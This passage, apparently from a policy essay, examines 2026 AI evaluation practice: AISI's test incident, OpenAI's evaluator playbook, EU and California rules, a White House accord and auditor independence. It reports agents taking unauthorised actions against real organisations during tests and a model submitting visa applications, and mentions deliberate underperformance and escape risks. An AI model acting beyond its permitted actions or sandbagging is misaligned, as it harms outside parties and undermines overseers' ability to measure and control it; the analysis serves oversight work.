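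AISI had its own incident later that month while comparing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access and without the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI has no model to sell, so its delay is some evidence that organisations can be slow to apply a lesson they already know even when they have no commercial reason to delay.

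AISI promised to justify internet access case by case, to monitor evaluations while they run, and to check that tasks can be solved in the intended way. On 28 September, it published the results of a new evaluation of how often models carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had taken two months to turn the most serious behaviour in its incident into something it could measure. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October.

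A second tester, Irregular, had also mistakenly let OpenAI models reach the internet. In response to both cases, OpenAI (2026) promised to review its terms for outside testing, including who approves internet access and when a test must stop.

These changes make evaluations safer, but they don't necessarily make scores more accurate. Good elicitation calls for powerful tools, large budgets and weak safeguards, much the same conditions that made the incidents possible. OpenAI found that using ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking benchmark more than a hundredfold. But a lab can't run all its cyber tests that way, because an attacker may get round those protections. If testers respond to the incidents by restricting tools and budgets, they may start to underestimate dangerous abilities again.

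### Why reporting standards go unused

Researchers have already proposed many things a lab should report, and *Evaluation Cards* collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers. It gives mostly practical reasons why earlier documentation schemes were little used. People had to fill in long forms by hand, often repeating what was already in a system card. Each scheme covered only part of the process, and the results were in separate documents that were hard to compare. Most schemes also had no supporting software. STREAM also has to be filled in by hand.

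*Evaluation Cards* tries to avoid having people fill in a form. Its software gathers published scores and benchmark descriptions, works out which names refer to the same model or test, and fills in as much of a standard record as it can. It then lists each missing setting for specialists, while a policymaker might see a plain sentence saying that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. The typical benchmark had 10.7 percent of the standard record filled in.

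This removes the work but doesn't make labs less reluctant to publish details, and no software can extract a token budget that a lab never published. The project also gives no grades and sets no pass mark, which makes it easy for labs to accept but also easy to ignore. The people interviewed for the project liked it, but there is no sign yet that it has led a frontier lab to add anything to a system card.

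OpenAI's playbook has a better chance of affecting practice, since the company can ask for the details it lists when arranging outside tests. In it, OpenAI tells evaluators to report tokens, attempts, time and cost, and to check for leaked answers, refusals, broken tasks, cheating and deliberate underperformance. These instructions cover most of the lessons labs have been slow to adopt, but the playbook's list of what future standards should require omits error bars.

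OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own harness. This is sensible, but it means the company being tested supplies part of the test setup. Evaluators can guard against that by also publishing results from their own harness.

NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics is voluntary, and changes in system cards are hard to trace to it. OpenAI says it wants its playbook to inform national and international standards, so the lab may be influencing the standards bodies instead of the other way round. That is a reasonable way to get practical standards quickly, provided someone else adds the items a lab would prefer to leave out.

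### What the law asks of an evaluation

The most direct duty comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code of practice, which offers a way to show compliance. The code calls on signatories to test models thoroughly enough that their abilities don't go undiscovered, and to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

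The code's term "appropriate" is vague. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to their three levels of access. The code also sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, which is specific enough for outsiders to check whether labs changed their behaviour.

For months after the code appeared in July 2025, labs mostly didn't give outside testers the 20 days it calls for. Testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and the testing times disclosed for launches in early 2026 were little longer. The European Commission's power to fine developers was not due to begin until August 2026, so labs may take the 20 days more seriously now. In the code's first year, though, the requirement had little visible effect.

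California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The act sets no standard for the quality of the evaluations. A lab could test a model once with a small token budget, report the score without an error bar, and still comply.

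Another part of the act, which may matter more, forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab cites a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety when its own staff have found that the model passes with a larger budget, the state might argue that this was misleading. That argument would not require a technical standard, though a court would need evidence from inside the lab.

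Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 in response to the California law. The framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers and describes how the company assesses risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that sabotage work or escape control. Anthropic presented much of this as building on what it had done under its own policy since 2023, so the law probably had little immediate effect on its tests. But the law made those tests harder to abandon, because a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published framework.

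That penalty also gives a lab a reason to promise very little. A framework that commits to "appropriate elicitation" is almost impossible to break, unlike one that commits to ten attempts and 50 million tokens. Compliance can then mean that lawyers check that every required heading is present and nobody asks whether the tests are any good. Medical journals partly addressed this problem with the registration number, which is easy to check. A token limit or a sample size would be as easy to check, but neither the act nor the code requires labs to publish one for every score.

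### The White House accord

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on outside audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as continuing self-regulation.

A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and that this prompted the first action by the government's new AI task force (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told labs to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

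The companies agreed to dates for the accord at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

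Fear of another incident seems to have shaped the accord more than evaluation science did. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the dated commitments mentions leaked answers, faulty graders, token budgets or error bars. An auditor could raise all of these, but a company could hire one to check only its network security.

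### Auditors who depend on the audited

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One auditor might have helped design the controls it later approves. Another might agree to leave the largest risks out of its assessment and then write a favourable report that customers take for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and submit to outside checks of their own work.

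Payment is the most obvious way that outside assessors come to depend on labs. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct pressure. But an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient, and so does one who takes no money but needs access to the next model. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but relies on companies for access and for the tokens it uses in testing.

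Public funding brings a different kind of dependence, on government. The US centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A government that wants its companies to win customers abroad may not welcome a harsh finding about one of them.

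The six companies could weaken their financial tie to auditors by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditors. No lab could then reward a lenient auditor with more work. But each lab would still decide which version of a model the auditor could test, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.
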